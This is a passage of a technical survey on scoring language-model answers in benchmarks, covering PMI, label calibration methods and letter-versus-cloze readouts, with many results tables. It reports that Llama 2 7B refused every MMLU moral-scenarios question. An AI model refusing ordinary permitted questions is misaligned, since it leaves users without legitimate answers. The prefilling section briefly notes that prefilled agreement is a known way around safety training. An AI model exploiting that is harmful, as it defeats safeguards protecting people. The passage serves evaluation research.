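If no wording belongs to two options, the sets G_ℓ together have a probability of at most 1. Subtracting PMA from both sides gives the bound

SFC ≤ 1 − PMA.

The argument also assumes that no option is the beginning of another. If one were, as "2" is of "200", PMA would count some probability twice.

The bound leads to a test for single predictions. In the worst case, all the probability outside the listed options belongs to other wordings of the runner-up. Competition therefore cannot change the prediction if

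1 − PMA < P(top option) − P(second option).

In Wiegreffe and colleagues' example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to other wordings of "puddle", their total would be 0.45, so the prediction would still be "whirlpool bath". If the two probabilities were 0.48 and 0.42, the prediction could change, but only if other wordings of "puddle" had more than 0.06 of the remaining 0.10.

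They tested six models from 2020 to 2022 on OpenBookQA, CommonsenseQA and part of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. OPT 30B and two versions of GPT-3, curie and davinci, were base models. Davinci-instruct-beta, text-davinci-003 and Google's FLAN-T5 had further training. Listing the options in the prompt is one way to raise the probability mass on them. The table gives zero-shot results on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%. In every column, the readout scores the full text of each answer.

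| Model | PMA, not listed | PMA, listed | Raw, not listed | PMI, not listed | Raw, listed | PMI, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 0.05% | 46.8% | 53.2% | 57.0% | 30.8% | 21.4% |
| GPT-3 curie | 0.15% | 39.0% | 47.2% | 51.0% | 30.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 0.19% | 54.7% | 58.2% | 63.6% | 38.0% | 23.8% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 0.05% | 72.8% | 59.2% | 66.6% | 52.2% | 32.4% |
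| FLAN-T5 | 7.5% | 98.2% | 68.0% | 75.2% | 86.8% | 71.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.0% | 74.1% | 62.8% | 66.6% | 76.2% | 74.2% |

Listing the options greatly raised the total probability that each of the six models assigned to them, but it lowered the raw accuracy of the three base models by 17 to 22 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a question without options is closer to the text these models learned to predict. With the options listed, FLAN-T5 gained 19 points and text-davinci-003 gained 13. FLAN-T5's training data included CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which probably helped it on those two benchmarks, but it also gained 18 points on MMLU.

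The probability mass on the options and the accuracy depend on different parts of the prompt. On MMLU, listing the options without the question raised the mass from 0% to 67%, averaged over the models. Adding the question then raised the mass by only about three points but raised accuracy by about 12 points. A model can give the listed strings a high probability just by repeating text from the prompt.

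PMI raised accuracy for all six models when the prompt did not list the options and lowered it for all six when it did. OpenBookQA was a partial exception, since PMI raised OPT's accuracy there from 34.0% to 44.4% even with the options listed. Wiegreffe and colleagues recommend using PMI for base models and leaving the options out of the prompt. For instruction-tuned models, they recommend listing the options without using PMI, and they prefer that the model answer with a letter, which introduces other biases.

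Their bound does not rule out competition where PMI works best. Without listed options or solved examples, at most 3.4% of predictions were guaranteed to be unaffected by competition, whatever the model or dataset. Nearly all the probability was outside the options, but much of it must have been on wrong answers and irrelevant text, so the amount of competition remains unknown. With the options listed, at least 80% of text-davinci-003's predictions and 86% of FLAN-T5's were guaranteed to be unaffected.

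### Adding up the wordings

A more direct test is to collect several wordings of each answer and see whether adding their probabilities helps. The studies of word groups did this for class labels. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) did something similar for whole answers. They had another language model generate up to five additional wordings of every option, and removed any wording that could stand for two different options.

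They tested models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, with five solved examples in the prompt. Adding up the probabilities of the wordings raised the accuracy of the English 8-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge from 54.4% to 57.3% but lowered it on HellaSwag from 54.6% to 51.5%. The accuracy of the other English models changed by one to three points. Accuracy can fall because the wrong options also get better wordings, and their original awkward phrasing may have made some of them easy to reject.

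These changes are small compared with PMI's gain of 25 points on OpenBookQA, but the experiment did not include OpenBookQA and used only six of the many possible wordings. The results suggest that competition between wordings has a modest effect on these tests, but the effect could be larger elsewhere.

Janeiro and colleagues recommend ParaEval, which uses the probability of each option's most probable wording instead of the sum across wordings. To test it, they trained some models on a collection of English text and others on its Spanish translation, so that both groups would have access to the same knowledge. On ARC-Easy, the English model with 1 billion parameters outscored its Spanish counterpart by 2.3 points with the original wordings and by 0.3 points with ParaEval.

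In an earlier zero-shot comparison of the two models, the gap was 5.3 points with the raw score and 4.4 with PMI. If wording caused the gap, PMI removed little of it. However, the two models may not have learned exactly the same things, and the prompt was in English for both, which put the Spanish model at a disadvantage.

Part of ParaEval's effect may also come from length. The instructions for writing new wordings called for a very short version of each option, and the raw score tends to be higher for short strings. The most probable wording of each option will therefore often be a short one, which reduces differences in length between the options.

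### What PMI corrects

Rearranging the formula for PMI shows what the raw score contains:

log P(y | x) = PMI_DC(x, y) + log P(y | x_domain).

The raw score is the PMI score plus the log of the answer's prior, so PMI removes the prior regardless of why it is high or low. An answer may have a low prior because it has many other wordings, but also because it is long, contains rare words or concerns an unusual subject.

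Whether removing the prior raises accuracy depends on whether the prior helps to find the correct answer. Holtzman and colleagues also tested a readout that ignores the question and picks the option with the highest prior. For the largest GPT-3, its accuracy helps to explain where PMI gains and loses:

| Test set | Chance | Highest prior | Change from raw to PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 10.6% | +24.8 |
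| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 16.3% | +5.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22.6% | +5.3 |
| COPA | 50% | 56.0% | +4.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 36.2% | −10.2 |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 43.5% | −4.1 |

On OpenBookQA, the option with the highest prior is correct much less often than chance, so removing the prior from the raw score greatly improves accuracy. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the prior favours the correct answer, so removing it discards useful information. COPA does not fit this pattern, so the prior cannot be the whole explanation.

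Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest the same conclusion. For their right-to-left models, they added the prior back to the score and changed nothing else. In the 2-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on OpenBookQA from 44.4% to 24.6% but raised it on PIQA from 57.1% to 68.7%.

The large gain on film reviews comes from a change in the decision threshold. Every review has the same two possible labels, so PMI only changes how much more probable "positive" must be than "negative" before the readout picks it. With the raw score, this threshold was wrong for the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Contextual calibration, which uses content-free inputs to estimate a model's preference for one label over another, corrects the same kind of error.

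Length normalisation may correct for some of the same differences in prior probability as PMI does. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that if most tokens are about equally common, the number of tokens in an answer roughly measures how improbable the answer is without the question.

### Removing only part of the prior

Kumar (2022), in *Answer-level Calibration for Free-form Multiple Choice Question Answering*, arrived at the same formula as PMI without assuming any competition. The reasoning was that all the options should be equally likely after a neutral prompt, and a language model has no reason to make them so. But Kumar argues that a model may rely less on the prior when the question is informative, and so subtracts only part of it:

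S(y) = log P(y | x) − g × log P(y | neutral prompt), with g between 0 and 1.

With g = 1 this is PMI, and with g = 0 it is the raw score. The value of g measures how similar the model's next-token distributions are after the question (p) and after the neutral prompt (q). If they are identical, the question has told the model nothing, and g is 1. Kumar tried two measures of similarity:

- one minus the total variation distance, g = 1 − ½ Σ |p_v − q_v|
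- the Bhattacharyya coefficient, g = Σ √(p_v × q_v)

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after the question and 0.5 each after the neutral prompt. The first measure would give g = 0.7 and the second about 0.95. The second is never smaller than the first, so it removes at least as much of the prior.

The table gives zero-shot accuracy for the largest GPT-2.

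| Test set | Raw | Full prior removed | Partly removed, first measure | Partly removed, second measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 37.2% | 47.9% | 46.2% | 49.7% |
| COPA | 74.2% | 79.2% | 81.6% | 80.0% |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 40.5% | 42.7% | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | 27.8% | 33.1% | 29.4% | 33.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 58.3% | 53.3% | 60.0% | 56.5% |
| PIQA | 70.7% | 60.0% | 71.6% | 70.8% |

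Partial removal kept most of the gains and avoided most of the losses. The first measure did better on ARC-Easy and PIQA, where the prior is useful, and the second did better on ARC-Challenge, where it is not. An experimenter would need labelled items to know which to choose.

Kumar also questions whether a loss of accuracy means that a readout is worse. In 65% of PIQA's two-option items, the correct option has the higher prior. The next table splits the results by whether the prior favours the correct option.

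| Readout | Prior favours the correct option | Prior favours the wrong option | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 94.3% | 26.8% | 60.5% |
| Full prior removed | 54.2% | 70.6% | 62.4% |
| Partly removed, second measure | 81.0% | 51.8% | 66.4% |

The raw score does well on PIQA mainly because it follows the prior, which is usually right. On a test where the prior was right for half the items and wrong for the other half, removing the full prior would have given slightly higher accuracy than the raw score, instead of accuracy almost 11 points lower. The raw score's lead on PIQA is therefore misleading if the test is meant to measure whether the model can use the question. But if the test is meant to measure whether the model can recognise a sensible answer by any means, removing the prior understates the model's ability, because the prior is part of what the model has learned.

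## Removing a model's prior preference for some labels

A classification test uses the same candidate labels for every item, so if a model gives one label too much probability regardless of the item, the readout can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced much of GPT-3's unstable accuracy to such preferences and proposed a simple correction, which they compared to zeroing a scale before weighing anything.

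Such corrections are called label calibration. In statistics, "calibration" usually means matching a model's confidence to its accuracy, which is a different goal.

### Where the preferences come from

The encyclopedia dataset DBPedia has 14 equally common classes, so a good classifier would output each about equally often, but GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how often each class name appears in Google's word counts and how often GPT-3 predicted that class in a zero-shot test. They call this common token bias, meaning that a word that is frequent in the training text tends to get a higher probability after any prompt. A correlation of 0.67 means that word frequency accounts for a little under half of the variation between classes, so it is probably not the only cause.

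Solved examples in the prompt add two more preferences. Majority label bias is a preference for the label that most of the examples have, and recency bias is a preference for the labels of the last examples. When the prompt for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 contained three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. With two examples in the prompt, swapping their order lowered its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. On DBPedia, the same model's accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the class of that example.

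These preferences usually shift the label probabilities for all test items in the same direction. With one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability above 0.5 for many unfavourable reviews, but the probability was usually even higher for favourable ones. Answering "positive" only when the probability exceeded 0.68 would have given 94% accuracy. Finding that threshold directly would require labelled reviews.

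### Contextual calibration

Zhao and colleagues estimate the threshold from a content-free input, a dummy item such as "N/A" that should favour no label. The method works as follows:

1. Put the dummy item into the template where the review would go, and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
2. Read the probabilities of the label words and divide them by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Repeat this with other dummy items and average the results to get p_cf(y) for each label y. The study used "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string.
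4. For each test item x, compute the label probabilities p(y | x) in the same way, and then the score p(y | x) / p_cf(y).
5. Output the label with the highest score.

The paper writes this as q = softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of label probabilities, b is zero and W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹. W is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/p_cf(y), so multiplying by it is the same as the division in step 4. The softmax does not change which label ranks first. Domain conditional PMI divides in a similar way, but takes its denominator from a short generic prompt instead of the full template.

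In one prompt with two solved examples, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8% after "N/A", which leaves 38.2% for "negative". Suppose a test review gets 58% for "positive" and 42% for "negative". The scores are then

positive: 0.58 / 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 / 0.382 = 1.10

and the label changes from positive to negative. Although "positive" is the more probable word, it is less probable after this review than after "N/A", which the method takes as a sign that the review is unfavourable. With two labels, the correction simply raises the threshold for "positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

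The table gives zero-shot accuracy before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Classes | GPT-2, 1.5B | GPT-3, 2.7B | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 44.0% → 60.0% | 44.7% → 63.2% | 43.9% → 73.9% |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 64.3% → 58.3% | 36.0% → 38.7% | 22.0% → 59.7% |
| TREC (type of question) | 6 | 24.0% → 37.3% | 31.0% → 38.8% | 47.4% → 57.4% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 60.0% → 82.0% | 57.2% → 71.4% | 71.6% → 75.8% |
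| RTE (does one text follow from another?) | 2 | 51.0% → 48.5% | 44.8% → 49.5% | 57.8% → 57.8% |
| CB (does one text follow from another?) | 3 | 44.6% → 17.9% | 44.6% → 50.0% | 30.4% → 48.2% |

On AG News, the calibrated 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model beat the uncalibrated 175-billion-parameter one by 19.3 points. Before calibration, the three models scored within a point of each other on this dataset, although the larger GPT-3 model has 65 times as many parameters as the smaller. After calibration, the largest model led by more than ten points. On DBPedia, the smaller GPT-3 model led the larger by 14 points before calibration and trailed it by 21 points after.

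GPT-2 lost accuracy on three of the six datasets. On CB, its accuracy fell from 44.6% to 17.9%. CB has only 56 test items, so chance affects the result a lot, but the drop still amounts to 15 more wrong answers.

Another group, Zhao, Nasukawa and colleagues (2023), found similar gains for GPT-2 on sentiment in *A Simple Yet Strong Domain-Agnostic De-bias Method for Zero-Shot Sentiment Classification*, which tested two prompts on seven datasets. Contextual calibration raised GPT-2 XL's average score from 44.7 to 63.0 with one prompt and from 50.1 to 67.1 with the other. The study reports a gain for RoBERTa with one prompt and a loss with the other, but RoBERTa's calibrated scores are identical for both prompts on every dataset, which suggests a copying error.

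Zhao and colleagues tested calibration on 15 prompt formats for film reviews to see whether it also reduces the effect of the template. Some formats contain a question, one is written like an encyclopedia article that quotes a critic, one uses the star ratings "0" and "5" as labels, and one puts the labels "liked" and "hated" after the word "I". All the prompts contained the same solved examples, so this was not a zero-shot test. Calibration raised the average and the worst accuracy and reduced the variation between formats, but some formats still did better than others. In Holtzman and colleagues' zero-shot test of 15 templates, PMI increased the variation for most models.

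Accuracy after calibration also depends on the dummy item. In a zero-shot test on AG News, accuracy was 48.5% without calibration, 57.3% with "abc" as the dummy item, 64.5% with "N/A" and 66.5% with the average of "N/A", "[MASK]" and the empty string. Zhao and colleagues chose that average because it did best on AG News, so the AG News result depends a little on labelled data. They then used the same average on all the other datasets.

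### Random words as the dummy item

Contextual calibration requires a neutral dummy item, but "N/A" is not always neutral. In *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) calibrated GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sentiment datasets. Calibrating with "N/A" biased the model towards "positive", and a longer string of "N/A"s increased the bias. This would happen if the model treated "N/A" as slightly negative text, because the division would then penalise "negative" for every review. Calibrating with random English words did not have this effect.

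The subject of a dataset can also create a preference that a general dummy item does not reveal. Fei and colleagues give the example of a set of tweets with the labels "hate" and "neutral", which are about equally common. After random English words, GPT-J favoured neither label. After random words taken from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. Even harmless tweets in such a dataset contain words that the model associates with hate speech, so the model labels most of them as hateful. The paper calls this domain-label bias and measures it as

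½ × Σ_y | P(y | random English words) − P(y | random words from the dataset) |,

which is about 0.45 for these tweets.

Their remedy, domain-context calibration, makes the dummy items out of the test texts themselves:

1. Put the words of all the unlabelled test texts into one pool.
2. Draw L words at random, where L is the average length of a text, and insert them into the template as a single item.
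3. Repeat this M times (20 in the paper) and average the label probabilities: P̄(y) = (1/M) × Σ_j P(y | random text j).
4. For each test item, output the label with the highest P(y | x) / P̄(y).

The random order destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary. Fifty unlabelled texts were enough for a stable estimate.

The next table gives the average zero-shot macro-F1, in per cent, on three sets of tweets labelled for hate speech, irony and offensive language.

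| Model | No calibration | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |

Contextual calibration made both models much worse here, while calibrating with random words from the tweets improved both by about ten points. Fei and colleagues picked these datasets for their high domain-label bias, so the table shows the random-word method at its best. Across 24 datasets, with eight solved examples in the prompt, this method raised GPT-J's average score by 20%.

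Label words unrelated to the subject, such as "X" and "Y", also avoided the preference for "hate". But GPT-J did best on that dataset with the labels "neutral" and "hate", after domain-context calibration had removed the preference. Keeping informative labels and calibrating the model's predictions therefore seems better than switching to unrelated labels.

### Tasks with two texts and labels with several tokens

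Some tasks ask about the relation between two texts, for example whether two questions mean the same thing. If both texts in the dummy item are "N/A", they are identical, and the sensible answer is "yes". The dummy item is then an example of one class instead of a neutral input, so dividing by the probabilities the model gives for it penalises "yes" for every real pair.

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) identified this problem in tests of PaLM 2, a family of Google models. On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the small version scored 81.2% with one solved example per class. Contextual calibration lowered this to 56.9%, close to chance, and domain-context calibration lowered it to 65.6%. Domain-context calibration uses random words, so the two texts are not identical, but the model may still treat two unrelated strings as an example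 of "no".

Identical texts may not fully explain the QNLI result. If the dummy item made "yes" too probable, dividing by that probability should have produced too many "no" answers, but Zhou and colleagues report that the calibrated predictions leaned towards "yes".

Labels with several tokens cause a different failure. Suppose a test item makes every token of a matching label twice as probable as it was after "N/A". Dividing the label's new probability by the old one then gives a ratio of 2 for a one-token label and 8 for a three-token label, so calibration unduly favors long labels. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* tested contextual calibration on eight datasets with multi-token labels, using Llama 3.1 8B and five solved examples. Calibration lowered the average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 15.4. Taking the nth root of an n-token label's probability before calibrating makes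 both ratios in the example 2, and it raised the average to 63.5.

This version was also the best on average in zero-shot tests. However, it lowered the score on AG News from 83.8 to 78.0 when the five examples included all four labels. The examples may have corrected the model's preference by themselves, so that calibration only added error.

### Estimating the preference from the test items

Zhou and colleagues avoid dummy items altogether. Their method, Batch Calibration, averages the model's output over M unlabelled test items x₁, …, x_M and subtracts the average from the score of each item:

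score(y) = log P(y | x) − (1/M) × Σ_i log P(y | x_i).

A label that is probable after every item has a high average, so subtracting the average removes its advantage. The method needs no extra runs of the model because the test already produces the label probabilities. About ten items gave a good estimate of the average, which can also be updated as new items arrive.

With two labels, all three methods do the same thing with different thresholds, as *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out. They answer "positive" if the log-odds, log [P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)], exceed a reference point c:

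| Method | Reference point c |
|---|---|
| No calibration | 0 |
| Contextual calibration | log-odds after a content-free input |
| Domain-context calibration | log-odds after random words from the test texts |
| Batch Calibration | average log-odds over the test items |

The invented model described earlier scored 50% on a balanced test because it always favoured "positive". It gave "positive" and "negative" probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 after favourable reviews, and 0.05 and 0.03 after unfavourable ones, so the log-odds of "positive" are 1.10 and 0.51. Batch Calibration sets the threshold at their average, about 0.80, which raises accuracy to 100%.

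Zhou and colleagues tested the methods on 13 datasets, 12 of which involve more than one text. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Model and prompt | No calibration | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S (small), zero-shot | 63.0% | 59.4% | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| PaLM 2-S, one example per class | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L (large), one example per class | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

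Batch Calibration performed best in all three settings, but most of its advantage came when the prompt included solved examples, which introduce majority and recency bias. In the zero-shot test, it gained only 1.1 points on average, though some tasks changed much more. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.8% on RTE and fell from 85.7% to 67.9% on CB.

Batch Calibration corrects for the choice of labels much better than for the choice of template. Zhou and colleagues tested it on RTE with one example per class. Across ten pairs of labels, including "good" and "bad" and several pairs of emoji, it raised average accuracy from 71.4% to 81.2%. Across ten templates, it raised the average only from 81.7% to 83.8%, and the gap between the best and worst template barely changed (7.6 points before, 7.2 after). A template can make a model less able to tell the classes apart, and changing the threshold can't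 fix that.

### The assumption that classes are equally common

A high average for "positive" can mean that the model favours the word, or that most of the reviews are positive. Batch Calibration attributes the whole difference between the labels' averages to the model, which is reasonable if the classes are equally common but can cause errors if they are not.

Suppose a test has 90 favourable reviews and 10 unfavourable ones, and a model with no preference for either label gives these outputs:

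| Reviews | Number | P(positive) | Log-odds (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favourable | 60 | 0.95 | 3 |
| Mildly favourable | 30 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Unfavourable | 10 | 0.12 | −2 |

Suppose a model assigns log-odds for "positive" of 3 to 60 strongly favourable reviews, 1 to 30 mildly favourable ones and −2 to 10 unfavourable ones. Without calibration, it labels every review correctly. Batch Calibration raises the threshold for answering "positive" to the average log-odds of 1.9, a probability of about 0.87. All 30 mildly favourable reviews are then labelled negative, and accuracy falls to 70%, below the 90% from always answering "positive". If half of the reviews were unfavourable and the favourable ones had the same mix, the average would be 0.17 and every label would stay correct.

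The zero-shot results for PaLM 2-S fit this account. Batch Calibration noticeably lowered accuracy on only four of the 13 datasets (CB, MRPC, QQP and BoolQ), and all four have uneven classes. In BoolQ, for example, about 62% of the questions have the same answer. But the correction can still help when classes are uneven. With one example per class, it raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on CB from 45.7% to 78.2%, presumably because the preference it removed was much stronger than the error it introduced.

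Zhou and colleagues use labelled items to adjust how strongly Batch Calibration corrects the scores. They multiply the average by a strength γ before subtracting it, and choose the γ that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled items. A γ of 0 gives the uncorrected readout, and a γ of 1 gives ordinary Batch Calibration. In a test with one example per class, tuning γ raised average accuracy from 74.3% to 75.3%, with the largest gains on CB, MRPC and QQP.

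Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, instead average within each true class, then average the results. In the example, the log-odds average 2.33 for favourable reviews and −2 for unfavourable ones, so the threshold is 0.17, as in the balanced test. Neither solution works without labels.

Contextual calibration makes a weaker assumption because it requires equal probabilities only after the dummy item, so its threshold doesn't depend on how many test items belong to each class. But if 90% of reviews are favourable, "positive" is the best guess before reading a review, and a correction that starts from 50% doesn't account for this.

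Using a batch of test items also gives the readout information that a single item would not provide. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) therefore distinguishes corrections that need only an empty input, corrections that use unlabelled test texts, and an ideal threshold found with the labels. Domain-context calibration uses the vocabulary of the test. Batch Calibration uses the model's outputs on other items, so adding or removing other reviews can change a review's label. On a balanced test, this reduces the task from classifying a review as favourable or not to classifying it as more or less favourable than the average one.

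An experimenter who knows that the classes are balanced knows something about the correct labels, even though this doesn't reveal the label of any single item. In practice, a system may have to classify one message at a time without knowing how common each class will be. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* treats Batch Calibration as a way to find where a preference lies, not as a correction for practical use.

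### Instruction-tuned models

Most of the large gains above come from base models. Fei and colleagues ran an early test on an instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-002 (a version of GPT-3), using the three sets of tweets and eight examples in the prompt. When the prompt also contained an instruction, contextual calibration lowered the average macro-F1 from 64.1 to 56.7, while domain-context calibration raised it to 68.1.

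Reif and Schwartz ran a much broader test, with 279 tasks and ten models of 7 to 40 billion parameters, half of them instruction-tuned. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it often harmed the instruction-tuned models. Domain-context calibration helped considerably when the prompt contained few or no examples, but it mostly did not help instruction-tuned models when the prompt contained eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that "N/A" and strings of random words are unlike anything these models saw during instruction tuning, so the models' responses to them are a poor guide to how they treat real items.

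The models did favor some labels over others. Reif and Schwartz measured how unevenly accuracy was spread across classes by dividing the standard deviation of the per-class accuracies by the overall accuracy. A model that gets 90% of one class and 10% of an equally common one right scores 0.8. With two examples or none in the prompt, every model averaged at least 0.6.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets with equally common classes. They also tested their own method, which subtracts average log-probabilities like Batch Calibration but computes the averages from 100 labelled items, with equal numbers from each class. The prompts contained two solved examples. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in points, for each type of question.

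| Questions | Model | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (4 datasets) | Base | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| | Instruction-tuned | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Does one text follow from another? (2) | Base | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| | Instruction-tuned | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Four lettered options (4) | Base | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| | Instruction-tuned | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Most of the gains remain after instruction tuning, but they shrink to a few points. On questions with four options, the models had little prior preference to remove, and contextual calibration made the base model choose some letters far too often.

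Calibration also changes how much better the instruction-tuned model appears to be. On bAbI, a set of simple reading questions, the instruction-tuned model led the base model by 27.6 points (86.6% to 59.0%) before calibration and by 3.2 points after Batch Calibration. On simple arithmetic, the base model went from 4.6 points behind to 2.3 points ahead. Much of the original difference on these two datasets was therefore due to the base model's preference for one of the answers, not to worse reading or arithmetic.

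Experimenters need to re-estimate the correction for each new model, prompt or dataset. Bhatt and Ivanova applied corrections estimated in one setting to another and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only about 10% of transfers succeeded between models of the same family or between prompts, and 22% between datasets with the same type of question.

These tests cover models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the 2026 comparison of methods used prompts with examples. In Bhatt and Ivanova's data, larger models had weaker preferences, so the largest models of 2026 may gain even less from calibration. Calibration can still help explain a strange result. *TriCalRAG* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults in computer systems, uses contextual and batch calibration to check whether its models' lopsided predictions come from a preference for certain labels.

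## Scoring an option letter or the answer itself

The corrections for length and wording exist because the readout scores the full text of each answer. An experimenter can avoid both problems by listing the options with letters in the prompt and scoring only the letter. The model then also has to match its answer to the right letter, which can introduce new errors.

### One question in two forms

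Take a chemistry question that asks in which form silicon most commonly occurs in nature. The cloze formulation leaves the four options out of the prompt:

```
Question: In which form does silicon most commonly occur in nature?
Answer:
```

The readout scores "Metallic element", "Sulfide", "Fluoride" and "Oxide" as continuations and picks the one with the highest score. The multiple-choice formulation lists them:

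```
Question: In which form does silicon most commonly occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

Scoring the option letter takes only one run of the model. The readout compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and ignores all other tokens.

To get the cloze version right, the model must give "Oxide" a higher score than three wrong answers that don't appear in the prompt. Other good continuations, such as "silica" and "sand", take probability away from "Oxide". Some exam questions hardly work in this form, because an answer such as "none of the above" means nothing unless the model can see the other options.

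In the multiple-choice version, every candidate is a single token, so length and wording no longer distort the comparison. The model can also compare the options and rule some out. But it has to connect an answer, such as "Oxide", with its letter, "D". *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) calls this symbol binding. The paper tests it by putting the same options in every possible order and measuring how often the model picks its most frequent answer. A model that always picks the same content scores 100%, even if the content is wrong. A model that always picks "A" scores 25% with four options, because each option has that letter in a quarter of the orders. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability under both orders of the same list.

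Gu and colleagues tested a model on MMLU in both forms throughout its training. Its letter accuracy stayed at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, but its cloze score was already rising before then. The model was therefore acquiring some of the knowledge before it could answer by letter, which a developer looking only at letter scores would have missed.

For strong models, the cloze score is the misleading one. Llama 3 70B (2024) scored 93.7% on ARC-Challenge by letter and 69.0% by cloze. Some of the 24.7-point gap may come from the model being able to compare the options, and some from removing the effects of length and wording, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed. Because neither form suits every model, Gu and colleagues' standard uses the higher of the two scores.

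### When the reply does not start with a letter

An instruction-tuned model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The correct answer is" and give the letter only later. The first-token readout still compares the four letters at the first position and returns one of them.

*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways first-token scoring can fail. In misalignment, the most probable first token is not an option letter. In misinterpretation, the token matches an option letter but does not stand for that option. For example, if a reply begins "A possible answer could be C", the readout records the article "A" as the answer.

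In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the first-token readout disagrees with the written reply in six instruction-tuned models. They used a trained classifier to identify the option each reply chose. The table gives their zero-shot results on MMLU, with the models prompted to answer with a single letter.

| Model | Readouts disagree | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written reply |
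|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two readouts gave different answers to more than half of the questions, but their accuracies differed by only six points. The accuracy gap can be much smaller than the disagreement rate because both answers can be wrong, and because questions that only one readout gets right can offset those that only the other gets right.

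On 414 survey questions about public issues, the disagreement ranged from 13.3% for Llama 2 70B to 66.2% for Llama 2 7B. Refusals caused part of it, because a model can refuse in words while the first-token readout still selects the most probable option letter. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written replies score zero there, while the first-token readout gives some credit. Which score is right depends on whether the test is meant to measure the model's knowledge or what a user would get from it.

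Showing the model the expected format did not reliably help. When the prompt included a dummy question with the line "Answer: C", the first-token readout chose "C" for about 85% of the survey questions on Llama 2 70B. It chose "C" for 32.1% when the prompt had no dummy question but told the model to start with a letter. The model's written replies to the dummy-question prompt were spread more evenly over the options.

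These models are all from 2023. Marcuzzo and colleagues later compared the first generated token with the most probable letter on GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, using one solved example in the prompt, and found that the two agreed closely. The readout is unlikely to fail when a model reliably follows the answer format.

### Starting the reply for the model

An experimenter who runs an open model can prefill its reply, which means writing the first words, and then read the next token. Prefilling first became known as a way to get around safety training, because a model whose reply already begins with agreement is more likely to comply with a harmful request. Cappelletti and colleagues used the prefix "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" to make the option letter the natural next token.

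The tests covered eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks. Average accuracy rose for every model, and the gains ranged from 1.8 points for Ministral-8B to 25.9 points for Gemma-2-9B. The table shows MMLU results for four of the models. The first two columns give the share of questions for which an option letter was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. For the accuracies, the model's answer is the most probable option letter, even if another token was more probable.

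| Model | Letter is top token | With prefix | Accuracy | With prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5% | 99.3% | 63.1% | 68.4% |
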